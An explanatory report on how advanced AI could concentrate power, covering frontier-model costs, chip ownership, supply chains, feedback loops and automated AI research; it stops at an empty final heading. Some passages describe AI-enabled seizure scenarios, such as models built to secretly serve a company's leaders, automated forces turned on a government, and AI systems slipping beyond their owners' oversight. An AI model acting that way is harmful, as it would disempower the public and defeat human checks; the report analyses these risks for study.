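# How Advanced AI Could Concentrate Power: The Mechanisms and Where Each Operates

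## What it means to concentrate power, and what has kept it spread out

Power concentration is a shift of power from many people or organisations to few. Several researchers argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause such a shift on an unprecedented scale, leaving a few companies, governments or individuals in charge of decisions that many people influence today. This concern applies just as much when AI systems do exactly what their operators want, because the operators then control whatever the systems can do.

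The usual definition of power comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), he defines it as the probability that an actor in a social relationship can carry out his will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. A government that could jail its critics but chooses not to still has power over them. Weber defined authority more narrowly, as the probability that particular people will obey a command. In his example, a big bank that can force other banks into a cartel has power over them, but it has authority only once its managers can issue orders and expect the other banks to follow them whatever they contain. If a whole economy relied on one company's AI models, that company could likewise dictate terms to everyone for years without having the authority to give orders.

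Power is already somewhat concentrated. According to *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's 2025 profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and more than two billion live in electoral democracies. No country earns much more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%.

Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* sets three conditions, all of which a case must meet to count as extreme.

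1. AI enables one actor, or a small group, to acquire power. The actor may be alone in having the best models, through a lead that grows over years, opens suddenly, or arrives in an instant when someone hacks a system or seizes it by force. It may own the chips and data centres. Or it may have something else that AI multiplies: of two governments with the same software, the one with the larger security service gains more.
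2. The actor uses this power to disempower a majority of people. It can do so politically, economically, by force, or through control of what they are able to know.
3. The new order becomes entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A leader might no longer need the generals or executives who could have removed him. Rivals might fall too far behind to catch up, or a society might come to depend on AI systems it cannot replace. Values built into those systems might also outlive the people who chose them, whereas in the past a ruler's death often brought change.

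The third condition matters most. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts it has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. By Hadshar's figures, most of humanity already lives without free elections, so a majority without a political voice would not be new. But those people live under many separate governments, which compete with one another and can fall. Under extreme power concentration, a small group would hold enough power to disempower most people in a way they could no longer contest or reverse. That group would have to overcome every important check, meaning anything that lets others limit a powerful actor, such as courts, elections, strikes, rivals, or refusal to obey.

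### Four domains of power

The sociologist Michael Mann divides power into ideological, economic, military and political, according to the kind of organisation that generates it, a scheme Domhoff explains in *The Four Networks Theory of Power*. Ideological power belongs to organisations that supply meaning, norms and ritual, and its most prominent holder in Western history was the Catholic Church. Economic power comes from control over how people extract, make, distribute and consume goods; the owner of the only mill in a valley has it. Military power is organised physical violence, such as that of an occupying army. Political power is the regulation of a territory, as when a government makes rules and runs courts. Writers on AI tend to widen the ideological domain to include control over facts and information, and Stead and Hobbs treat ideology and information together.

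Holders of one kind of power can convert it into another. As trade grew in medieval Europe, merchants needed protection from bandits and petty rulers and wanted access to new markets, so they lent money to kings, who used it to raise larger armies. Those armies won territory, which brought more trade. Mann concludes from many such cases that no single kind of power is the basis of the others, although one or two usually dominate in a given society.

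Other theorists dispute Mann's decision to treat military power as a separate domain. Hall and Schroeder's *An Anatomy of Power* describes this as the most distinctive part of his model, since most social theory uses only the other three domains. Mann's reasons are historical. Many states never controlled all the armed forces on their territory, and even an army that formally belongs to the state can overthrow the government. The second reason seems decisive for AI. The people who hold office may not be the people who can direct a fleet of autonomous weapons, and a scheme that merged political and military power would hide when the two groups diverge.

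The division also helps explain why power has stayed dispersed. A general's rank does not let him set interest rates, and a billionaire's wealth does not let him put anyone in prison. Converting one kind of power into another takes time and requires the cooperation of people who may want something in return. Medieval Europe is an unusually clear example of dispersed power. Its kings were weak, and the Church supplied a common order that none of them controlled. This left room for merchants and artisans to build institutions with a degree of independence that Mann finds in no other civilisation.

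### Why rulers and owners have needed other people

That need for cooperation goes well beyond bargains between elites. Weber observed that controlling any considerable number of people normally requires a staff, a dependable group who carry out the ruler's general policy and specific commands. He thought pay alone held such a staff together badly. Habit, personal loyalty and a belief that the ruler had a right to command also helped, but people can withdraw all of these.

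Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, trace the same dependence through the rest of society. States have needed citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. Following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, they argue that this reliance pushed states towards more inclusive institutions. States that had to compete economically had reason to build schools because they needed educated workers, and those that needed a motivated army from the general population had reason to extend political rights. Even tax collection depends mostly on people paying without coercion. Autocrats are less exposed to this pressure, but a totalitarian state still needs people to staff its security service, and they can refuse an order or stand aside while others topple the regime. These pressures are easy to overlook because every society has had them, but Kulveit and colleagues suspect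 that they do more than elections to keep states responsive.

Large projects and companies also depend on the cooperation of many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to operate, according to 80,000 Hours. Leaders have to persuade a workforce of that size that the work is at least acceptable. If they fail, employees can strike, leave or talk to the press.

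Some evidence suggests that this check weakens when circumstances change. Domhoff reports that before the first civilisations, ordinary members of a group may have restrained would-be rulers with gossip, scorn, shunning and, if necessary, assassination. They could also leave. Fixed hierarchies took hold where farming on flooded river plains, close to regions with different goods to trade, tied people to one place, which Mann calls the "caging" of populations. Nobody had to forbid people to leave, because they would have lost too much by going.

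Rulers' dependence on people does not guarantee decent government. Slavery and totalitarian rule both flourished while rulers needed people. Weber himself described rulers who shared an interest with their guards, faced helpless subjects, and could drop even the pretence of legitimacy. Refusal works only when enough people refuse together, which is why scholars often treat a coup as a coordination problem. States that live on oil revenue are already somewhat independent of the public because they depend little on taxes, but even they have needed soldiers and officials.

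Rivals have been the other main restraint on power. European capitalism developed among several states of roughly equal strength, none of which could absorb the rest. Governments have fallen under pressure from foreign powers, and dominant firms have lost their position to competitors.

### What AI could change

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Its developer trains it by having computers process enormous quantities of data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it performs well. Running the model means using it after training, whether to answer a question or to carry out a task that takes days. Both training and running use compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips, which analysts often measure in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Training determines how capable a model is, while the compute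 left for running it determines how many copies can work at once. An organisation with a thousand times as many chips as another can, very roughly, run a thousand times as many copies of the same model.

There are two claims about how AI could concentrate power. One is that AI can remove the need for people. If machines replace workers, officials and soldiers, and taxes on the machines' owners fund the state, then people can no longer constrain those in power by withholding their labor or taxes. The other claim is that AI can give one actor a large lead over its rivals. The most discussed route is an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid progress driven by AI systems that do AI research. Such a lead might be brief, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes ways to make it permanent, such as filing expansive patents on an unprecedented scale or using the influence it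 brings to shape national and international regulation.

Either claim could be true without the other. Suppose a dozen companies sell equally good AI and it replaces most workers. Owners gain at the expense of employees, but no single owner dominates. Or suppose one government has an overwhelming advantage in hacking while nearly everyone still has a job. Its rivals are in danger, but its citizens can still strike. If both claims hold, the extreme outcomes become much easier to reach.

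Accounts of concentration tend to overlook that a small group may not take charge when people stop being necessary. Kulveit and colleagues consider a future in which AI systems take over decisions and work too fast, and on too large a scale, for anyone to oversee, so that even their nominal owners lose control. The argument that human redundancy leads to rule by a small group therefore also has to assume that the group keeps control of its AI systems.

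Developers could also try to build refusal into AI models. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes an instruction from the document that the AI company Anthropic uses to shape the values of its model, Claude. Under that instruction, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. This would partly restore the old check, but it would be more fragile because all copies of a model share the values its developer gave them, while soldiers each have their own conscience.

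### Who could gain power, and whether anyone has to plan it

Three kinds of actor could use advanced AI to concentrate power, and each faces different checks. Boards, senior executives, employees and regulators can restrain the leaders of an AI company. Courts, the legislature, voters, and the officials and officers who carry out orders can restrain a head of government. Other states' economies and armies can restrain a state that seeks to dominate them. Such dominance can look harmless to the state's own citizens if they still have honest elections, but most of the world's people would have no vote in them.

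A safeguard against one of these actors may help another. Closer government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for executives to take power but, as 80,000 Hours points out, could make it easier for officials.

Power can change hands by seizure or by drift. In a seizure, someone intends the result, as when an officer turns automated forces on the government or a company's leaders build models that secretly serve them. Drift can happen without such a plan. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, each firm hands work and decisions to AI because its competitors do, and each state does the same for fear of other states. Firms and states that hold back lose ground. The companies that profit then spend some of their gains on shaping policy and public opinion, which brings further profit. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a possible result in which elections continue and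 the candidate who offers the nicest material benefits wins. People would go along with this because they were getting rich, while a handful of oligarchs decided foreign policy and investment. Qureshi also quotes her doubting that checks and balances that evolved to work at human speed would still work at AI speed.

Seizure and drift differ in intent, and either can be fast or slow. A patient conspirator may take twenty years, while competition can transform an industry in two. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) draws a different distinction, based on pace, between "decisive" failures, which follow a clear trigger, and "accumulative" ones. Intent affects what anyone can do in response. A law can forbid a coup and a court can try the plotters, but with drift there is nobody to put on trial, since every step may be legal and sensible for the person who takes it.

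*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of drift assume uninterrupted progress in AI even while the institutions around it decay. That is a strong assumption, because AI development needs capital, electricity and a functioning state, and serious social disorder might undermine all three. The objection weakens accounts that end in general collapse much more than it weakens Hadshar's, in which the economy booms throughout.

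Seven mechanisms could cause such shifts. The cost of building frontier AI could limit its development to a few organisations, and self-reinforcing advantages could widen their lead. AI could replace human labour and remove the bargaining power that comes with it. Private infrastructure could merge with state authority. Surveillance could stop opposition before it organises, and control over information could keep people from seeing a reason to oppose anything. Machines that follow orders could replace soldiers and officials who might have refused.

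## The cost of building frontier AI

A company has to spend billions of dollars on a frontier model before the model earns anything. Few organisations can raise that much, and those that can all need chips and data centres from a handful of suppliers. The cost could therefore concentrate power among these developers and their suppliers.

### Why size is an advantage

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides a developer's costs into three kinds. Pre-training, the long computation that produces the basic model, is a large fixed cost that the developer pays once, regardless of how many customers it has. Fine-tuning adapts the model to a particular use, such as medical records, and adds a smaller fixed cost for each adaptation. Running the model is a variable cost that is low per request and rises with the number of requests.

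A made-up example shows why these costs favour large firms. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop, and over its lifetime customers want 20 quadrillion tokens, the word fragments by which developers measure and price text. One firm serving the whole market would have to recover $0.50 per million tokens to pay for development. If four firms each developed an equally good model and shared the market equally, each would sell 5 quadrillion tokens and have to recover $2 per million. With a running cost of $1 per million tokens, the single firm breaks even at $1.50 and each of the four at $3. A firm that captured the whole market could charge $2.50, which none of its old rivals could match without a loss, and still make $1 per million tokens.

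Economists call this an economy of scale, and a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several is a natural monopoly. AI models also bring economies of scope, because the same model can correct prose, check code and give health advice. The developer can spread the fixed cost over many industries, whereas a newcomer that serves only hospitals has to recover all of it from hospitals. The newcomer could build on another company's model instead, but it would depend on that supplier.

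How many developers can survive depends on whether the market grows faster than the cost of entry. If customers pay $40 billion a year above running costs, and competing at the frontier costs each firm $10 billion a year, four firms can break even. If that cost then triples while the market only doubles, only two can. Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear whether the market or the cost will grow faster.

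They also worry that the market could tip, as many digital platform markets did after the early 2000s. Many firms entered those markets and lost money for years, until the losses drove most of them out and the survivors could charge monopoly prices. AI lacks one of the forces that tipped those markets, since a ChatGPT user gains little when other people join. But it has the same economies of scale, and many users stay with the product they know.

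One weakness in the argument from scale is that running costs are low only compared with development costs. An ordinary software company can serve another user for almost nothing. With AI, as Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* explains, ten times as much use costs the provider roughly ten times as much. Size therefore gives a developer a much weaker advantage on running costs, which are a large share of the largest developers' spending.

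### What a place at the frontier costs

Compute is the largest expense. In *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found usable spending breakdowns for three developers, Anthropic and the Chinese companies Minimax and Z.ai. Chips and computing time made up between 54% and 62% of their spending.

Published training costs understate the cost of building frontier AI. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the compute that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and a trend of such spending roughly tripling every year. But these estimates usually cover only the final training run and leave out the earlier experiments, which take most of a developer's research compute.

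A developer's whole compute budget is a better guide to the cost of building frontier AI. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between research and serving customers, which would put research at around $8 billion. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, so the same split would mean $25 billion for research. Anthropic's computing capacity cost almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to figures in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

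Most of this money pays for other companies' buildings and machines. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre, which draws enough power for several hundred thousand homes, costs $38 billion up front. Nvidia's chief executive has put the figure as high as $50 billion, according to The Information. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

The main builders are the hyperscalers, companies that own very large data centres: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and usually Oracle. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their expected capital spending on AI at nearly $700 billion for the year. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that their total capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Past that point, even these companies, the richest in the industry, would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep building at this pace.

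### The supply chain

Nvidia designs most of the chips. In late 2025 its products supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei designed most of the rest. Korinek and Vipra quote a figure of 98% for early 2024, but it covers only graphics processors. It therefore excludes Nvidia's most serious competition, the specialised tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs for itself. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, reaching the equivalent of two million of Nvidia's H100 chips in the third quarter.

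Chip manufacturing is far more concentrated than chip design. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD send their designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which has about 90% of the world's capacity for advanced chips, by Epoch AI's estimate. TSMC needs machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

Every leading AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the chip in use. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Four American chip designers bought almost the entire supply in the second half of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production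 lines.

Money can solve some shortages faster than others. The same four designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced processor production in 2025, so they could get more by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops. They could not do this with memory or the packaging that joins memory to processor, because they already took over 90% of both. Increasing the supply required new factories. A well-funded newcomer with no existing contract is therefore at a disadvantage that money alone may not remove for years.

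Electricity is a bottleneck, but no single company controls it. Data centres need large grid connections and permits, which are slow to obtain, but many developers hold them. Anthropic, for example, is getting capacity at five sites from several developers.

Skilled researchers are scarce too. According to Korinek and Vipra, researchers prefer employers with plenty of compute, so newcomers often have to pay extra to hire them away from the leading companies. Universities also have trouble keeping them. The share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022. Unlike a chip factory, though, researchers can leave and start a competitor. Former OpenAI employees did this when they founded Anthropic, but they still needed chips from other companies.

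### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. By its estimate, Google alone owned about a quarter of the total, the equivalent of some five million H100s.

Epoch AI bases these figures on chip sellers' revenue, from which it estimates how many chips they sold. It then divides the chips among owners using company filings, analysts' estimates and reports of large purchases, and runs simulations to estimate the uncertainty. It converts each type of chip into H100-equivalents by comparing peak speeds, which real workloads may not reach. The totals also include delivered chips that are not yet running. Correcting for these weaknesses could change the exact percentages, but no plausible correction would make ownership look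 dispersed.

Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers. That figure excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's total compute, but even its highest estimate, 1.6 million, is about a third of what Google owns. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a newer estimate, from October 2026, based on customs records and domestic production, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The 10% and 5% figures can both be right, because the first covers chips located in China and the second covers chips owned by Chinese companies.

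Owning chips is different from using them. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates, published in September 2026, for the five developers thought to have the most compute.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main source of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent, Google |
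| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rents from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Its parent, Meta, plus some rented capacity |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own data centres |

OpenAI may have used more compute than any other developer while owning hardly any of it. Amazon and Microsoft own enormous numbers of chips, but their AI laboratories appear less advanced than Google's or Meta's. Chip ownership is therefore a much better guide to who can refuse to supply compute than to who has the best models.

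The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest went to uses such as smaller developers' models and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media. The five developers' share could grow quickly. If OpenAI and Anthropic had 20% between them and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's supply tripled, they would be using about 80% in five years. Epoch AI offers this only as an illustration, and growth at that rate would soon require more spending than the present economy could support.

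### Who gains a veto

A developer that rents its compute depends on its cloud provider's willingness to keep supplying it, and that provider may also be its investor and competitor. In 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, had invested close to $14 billion in it, and was developing its own models. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft could use this position to "strangle" OpenAI.

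Google has even more roles in Anthropic's business. It competes with Anthropic through its Gemini models and rents computing capacity to it. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026) notes that Google also supplies Anthropic's chips and backs the company financially. Anthropic has also agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, another direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year.

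None of these cloud providers has an unlimited veto over the AI companies that depend on it. OpenAI has since signed contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon, and Anthropic also uses several providers, so a refusal by one would hurt either company without closing it. A provider that has borrowed to build data centres also needs the revenue. But an AI company can leave only if another provider has chips available, and supply was so tight in the first months of 2026 that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30%. When chips are this scarce, a provider can do an AI company a lot of damage merely by giving the next batch to other customers.

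Anthropic's borrowing shows that a developer can finance infrastructure well beyond its own means if suppliers back the debt. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, the company announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that investors have since committed to the plan. About $34.5 billion of this pays for TPU systems, and Broadcom, which sells TPUs, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of the debt that Broadcom supports but demanded 8.5% on the part it does not, partly because the supported lenders are also repaid first. The other $15.2 billion pays for data centres, with Google backing the rent.

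This is good evidence that capital alone does not keep newcomers out. Investors lent a young company more than five times its yearly revenue. But they lent most of it relying on guarantees from two large suppliers, Google and Broadcom, which gained from selling more chips. A developer that these suppliers did not want to support would have had to borrow on worse terms, and perhaps could not have borrowed as much.

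A company is vertically integrated when it controls successive stages of production, as Google does with chips, data centres, models and office software. This can benefit customers, because a single company need not add a profit margin at every stage, but it can also let the company cut its rivals off from chips or users. Korinek and Vipra add that one company can gain control of another without a formal takeover. In March 2024 Microsoft paid the start-up Inflection AI $650 million for a licence and hired its co-founders and most of its staff. Amazon and Google made similar deals with other small developers.

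The suppliers' power lies mostly in their ability to refuse to supply AI developers. Microsoft, for example, could make OpenAI's work slower and more expensive, but this would not let it decide what OpenAI's models do.

### New entrants and falling prices

Korinek and Vipra found many newcomers and low prices, which suggests that high costs were not a firm barrier to entry. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead over all other models. By November 2024, sixteen developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking based on users' comparisons of answers, and OpenAI's best model would beat Google's only about 55% of the time. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in under twenty months, and many observers thought the leading companies' prices barely covered their running costs.

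Elon Musk's xAI was the most striking newcomer, reaching third place within seventeen months of its founding. The example is more ambiguous now that xAI is part of SpaceX and rents some of its data centres to Anthropic and Google, though it is also expanding its own capacity. Musk showed that an outsider could reach the frontier, but very few others could have paid for the attempt.

The price of using AI at a given level of performance has kept falling. Epoch AI compared models on six benchmarks over three years and found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The rate depends heavily on the test and the method. Epoch AI's estimates for other levels of performance ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, while *The Price of Progress* (2025) found declines of 5- to 10-fold a year.

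All of them measure the price of a fixed level of performance, but a company competing at the frontier has to match the best performance available, which keeps improving. Suppose training becomes ten times more efficient in a year. A follower can now reproduce last year's $10 billion model for $1 billion. The leader gets the same efficiency gain, so if it raises its budget to $30 billion, it gets thirty times as much useful computation as it did last year. Matching the leader would then cost three times as much as it did a year ago, even though last year's model costs 90% less to reproduce.

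Actual spending fits this pattern. Anthropic's compute spending rose about ninetyfold between 2023 and late 2026, while the price of a given capability fell sharply. The same thing happened with chips on a smaller scale. Nvidia's leading chip of 2022 cost six times as much as its 2016 predecessor but performed seventeen times as much computation per dollar, and customers responded by buying far more chips. An earlier version of *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running benchmarks had stayed flat or increased even as each level of performance got cheaper, often because the best models use so much computation.

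Falling prices make it hard for the leading companies to grow rich on an old model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reported that open models that run on a home computer trailed the frontier by a year or less, so a company that stopped improving its model would soon lose its customers to cheaper imitations. The leaders therefore have to keep paying the fixed cost of building new models, which also makes it hard for anyone else to join them.

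How much power comes from having frontier AI depends on what people use AI for. An accounting firm has no reason to pay for a better model once a cheap one can do accounts. But a team defending a bank against hackers needs AI at least as good as the hackers have. The cost of building frontier AI matters most in contests like this, where being slightly behind can mean losing, and much less in the ordinary economy.

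### What policy could change

Breaking up a natural monopoly is an awkward remedy, because each of the resulting companies has to pay the fixed cost again. Korinek and Vipra suggest treating the most important models somewhat like electricity. A developer would have to serve similar customers on similar terms, and could not favour its own products over those of other companies that rely on its model. Monopolists in some industries already have to give competitors access to essential facilities, and regulators could apply the same principle to these models.

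Competition authorities could also examine exclusive cloud contracts and treat deals like Microsoft's with Inflection as takeovers. In July 2024, the American, British and European authorities issued a joint statement about concentrated control of AI's inputs and partnerships that might reduce competition. But authorities struggle to act quickly enough. Under the European Union's Digital Markets Act, a company must meet the criteria for a "gatekeeper" for three years before the strictest rules apply, and in AI three years can span several generations of models. Undoing a merger also works badly, because the buyer has usually absorbed the other company's secrets by then.

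Public compute, which a government pays for and makes available to researchers or smaller companies, would address the shortage directly. Korinek and Vipra think that public funding could help universities keep the people who train the next generation of researchers. Using public compute to compete at the frontier would be extremely expensive. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside a little over $50 billion for the entire US semiconductor industry, and OpenAI alone plans to spend about that much on compute in 2026. A modest public cluster could still let outsiders study AI systems without asking a hyperscaler for capacity, but a very large one would give the officials who allocate it the power to block projects by refusing them capacity.

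More competition can also make AI less safe. Developers in a close race may cut corners, and Korinek and Vipra accept that publishing a model's parameters, though excellent for competition, would no longer be feasible if the model were dangerous enough. Requiring cloud owners to treat all developers fairly avoids part of this conflict between competition and safety, because it limits the owners' power without forcing anyone to release a model.

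### States that depend on foreign suppliers

High costs primarily create economic power within the AI industry, including the power to decide who gets chips, at what price and on what conditions. They do not by themselves give a company political or military power. They affect governments mainly because the supply chain crosses borders, and a state that cannot build frontier AI has to get it from abroad.

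The European Union had no company among the four leading developers that Korinek and Vipra ranked in 2024, despite the Dutch monopoly on lithography machines. Google and Anthropic released early models later in Europe than elsewhere, which showed that European regulators risk losing access to the products if they write strict rules.

China has its own AI developers and its own chip designer, Huawei, but the United States and its allies control much of the equipment and memory that Huawei needs. Samsung alone shipped an estimated seven million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024, before new American export controls closed the market. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. China's six leading AI companies together also earn only about a tenth as much from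 AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they have much less revenue to cover their fixed costs.

Although the United States is in the strongest position, it still depends on other countries. Its companies design the chips, but they need factories in Taiwan, memory from South Korea and machines from the Netherlands. The credit insurer Atradius calculates that Asian economies supply 65% of measured exports of the goods AI requires. TSMC is building factories in Arizona, which will slowly reduce this dependence.

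Most other countries lack comparable bargaining power. They have to rent computing power from companies that are mostly American and buy chips under rules that the US government can change. In April 2025 the United States extended its export controls to a chip that Nvidia had designed for China, then partly relaxed them later that year.

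## Advantages that reinforce themselves

High costs explain why so few organisations build frontier models, but one of them will pull away from the others only if being ahead makes it grow faster. Three feedback loops could have this effect. In the first, revenue pays for compute, compute improves the models, and better models bring in more revenue. In the second, users generate data that improves the product, which attracts more users, and over time users find it harder to leave. In the third, AI systems do research that leads to better AI systems.

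A feedback loop can make every company grow without widening the relative gap between them. If two companies both double in size every year, the ratio between their sizes stays the same. The larger company's advantage reinforces itself only if being larger makes it grow faster.

### Revenue, compute and capital

A developer sells access to its models and spends much of the income on compute for experiments and bigger training runs. The resulting models attract competitors' customers or let the developer charge more. Suppose two companies share a market worth $60 billion a year, one earning $40 billion and the other $20 billion, and each spends half its revenue on research. The leader outspends its rival two to one. If a quarter of the rival's customers then switch to the leader's better model, revenues become $45 billion and $15 billion, and the leader outspends its rival three to one. But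 if customers can't tell the two models apart, nobody switches and the ratio stays at two to one.

Investors weaken the loop by financing developers based on expected future earnings, as Anthropic's lenders did. The industry's history also does not look like one in which the leader keeps pulling further ahead. OpenAI had a clear early lead, but Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic caught up and that its sales explain why the whole industry's revenue seemed to be accelerating.

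In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue more broadly that AI favours ever larger pools of capital, regardless of who builds the models. They start from the fact that information costs almost nothing to copy, so in a competitive market its price falls towards zero and the people who produce it, such as journalists and researchers, struggle to get paid. Until now, the difficulty of extracting insights from information has protected some of its value. A company might have needed years of specialist work to find a profitable idea in the published research on batteries. If everyone can use AI to find it in an afternoon, finding it gives nobody an edge, and the profit goes to whoever can afford to build the factory first.

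It has long been unclear whether large pools of capital earn better returns than small ones, but Vincent and colleagues think that with AI they will. Owners would then do best by merging their capital and handing decisions to a few people or AI agents with very broad authority. Vincent and colleagues call the extreme case a "capital singularity", in which one or a few actors would end up with most financial, informational and market power.

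The argument comes with no new data, and its last step is the weakest. Thousands of separate investors can fund a large project together, as they do now, and then disagree about what to fund next. The argument is much stronger if investors also hand over decisions about how their money is used.

### Users and their data

Each request to an AI system can leave a record that the developer can use to train its next model. The record may show whether the user accepted code the system wrote, asked again in different words or gave up. A developer with more users collects more of these records. Vincent and colleagues describe billions of seemingly low-stakes transactions in which people trade data for a service. Individuals have little bargaining power in these transactions because losing one person's records would hardly affect the developer.

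More data helps less and less, though. A developer learns very little from the ten-millionth request to shorten an email, so a company with a tenth of the users may learn nearly as much about ordinary requests. Records of rare and difficult work, such as a long chip-design project in which engineers corrected an AI's mistakes, are probably worth more. Only companies whose models are already good enough for such work can collect these records.

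Leaving a supplier also gets harder the longer a customer stays. A law firm that has connected an AI system to its files, written hundreds of instructions for it and trained its staff to use it would have to redo all of this to switch. This difficulty can protect the supplier's income after its models fall behind, but it doesn't make the models any better. AI agents that can move the files and rewrite the instructions may also make switching easier. In June 2026, the AI researcher Cotra still found ChatGPT and Claude "fairly interchangeable" (*Could a company overpower nations?*, 2026).

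Vincent and colleagues want the producers of information to bargain collectively. Journalists, scientists or the users of a service would pool their data and appoint a trusted intermediary to negotiate with AI companies over payment and permitted uses. Competition law may prevent this, because sellers who agree on terms can look like a cartel, so Vincent and colleagues ask regulators for an explicit exemption. However, expensive licences would add to the fixed cost of building a model, which the largest developers can most easily afford. Vincent and colleagues also suggest a shared pool of data that anyone except the market leaders could use freely, which would avoid this problem.

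### AI systems that do AI research

A company can get more out of its existing chips by improving its software, meaning the algorithms that train and run its models. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI systems did all of this work. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or smarter ones, which would improve the software further. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work.

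A simple version of the growth model shows which of these effects is stronger. Let *R* be all the research done so far and *A* the efficiency of the software, and suppose *A* = *R*^*r*. Every doubling of accumulated research then multiplies efficiency by 2^*r*. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the amount of research per year is proportional to *A*, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(1 − 1/*r*), so growth speeds up over time if *r* is above 1 and slows down if *r* is below 1.

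If *r* is 1.5, each doubling of efficiency takes about 21% less time than the one before. If the first takes six months, the formula implies infinitely many doublings in less than two and a half years. That is impossible, so *r* would have to fall at some point as the software neared its limits, but the software could improve a great deal before then. If *r* is exactly 1, the doublings come at a steady pace. If *r* is 0.7, each takes about 35% longer than the last, and progress keeps slowing even though AI is doing all the research.

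Eth and Davidson conclude from the past rate of algorithmic progress that the loop could overcome diminishing returns, which in this model means that *r* could be above 1. But that rate may overstate what research alone would produce, because human researchers also had more compute every year, and the extra compute may have produced some of the gains.

Compute is also the main practical obstacle, because researchers have to test their ideas and many tests need a lot of it. If a project spends 60% of its time on experiments and AI does the other 40% a hundred times faster, the project finishes only about 1.7 times as fast. Training a new model from scratch also takes months. Eth and Davidson accept both constraints but reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too. If better algorithms also cut the experiment time to a tenth, the same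 project would finish almost 16 times as fast.

Gains in efficiency will substantially reduce the time researchers spend waiting for experiments only if small experiments show what will succeed in a large model. Otherwise, researchers will use every gain to run bigger experiments. If experiments are the bottleneck, the company with the most chips has the advantage, but if they aren't, a smaller company that automates its research first could overtake it.

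### Signs that the research loop has begun

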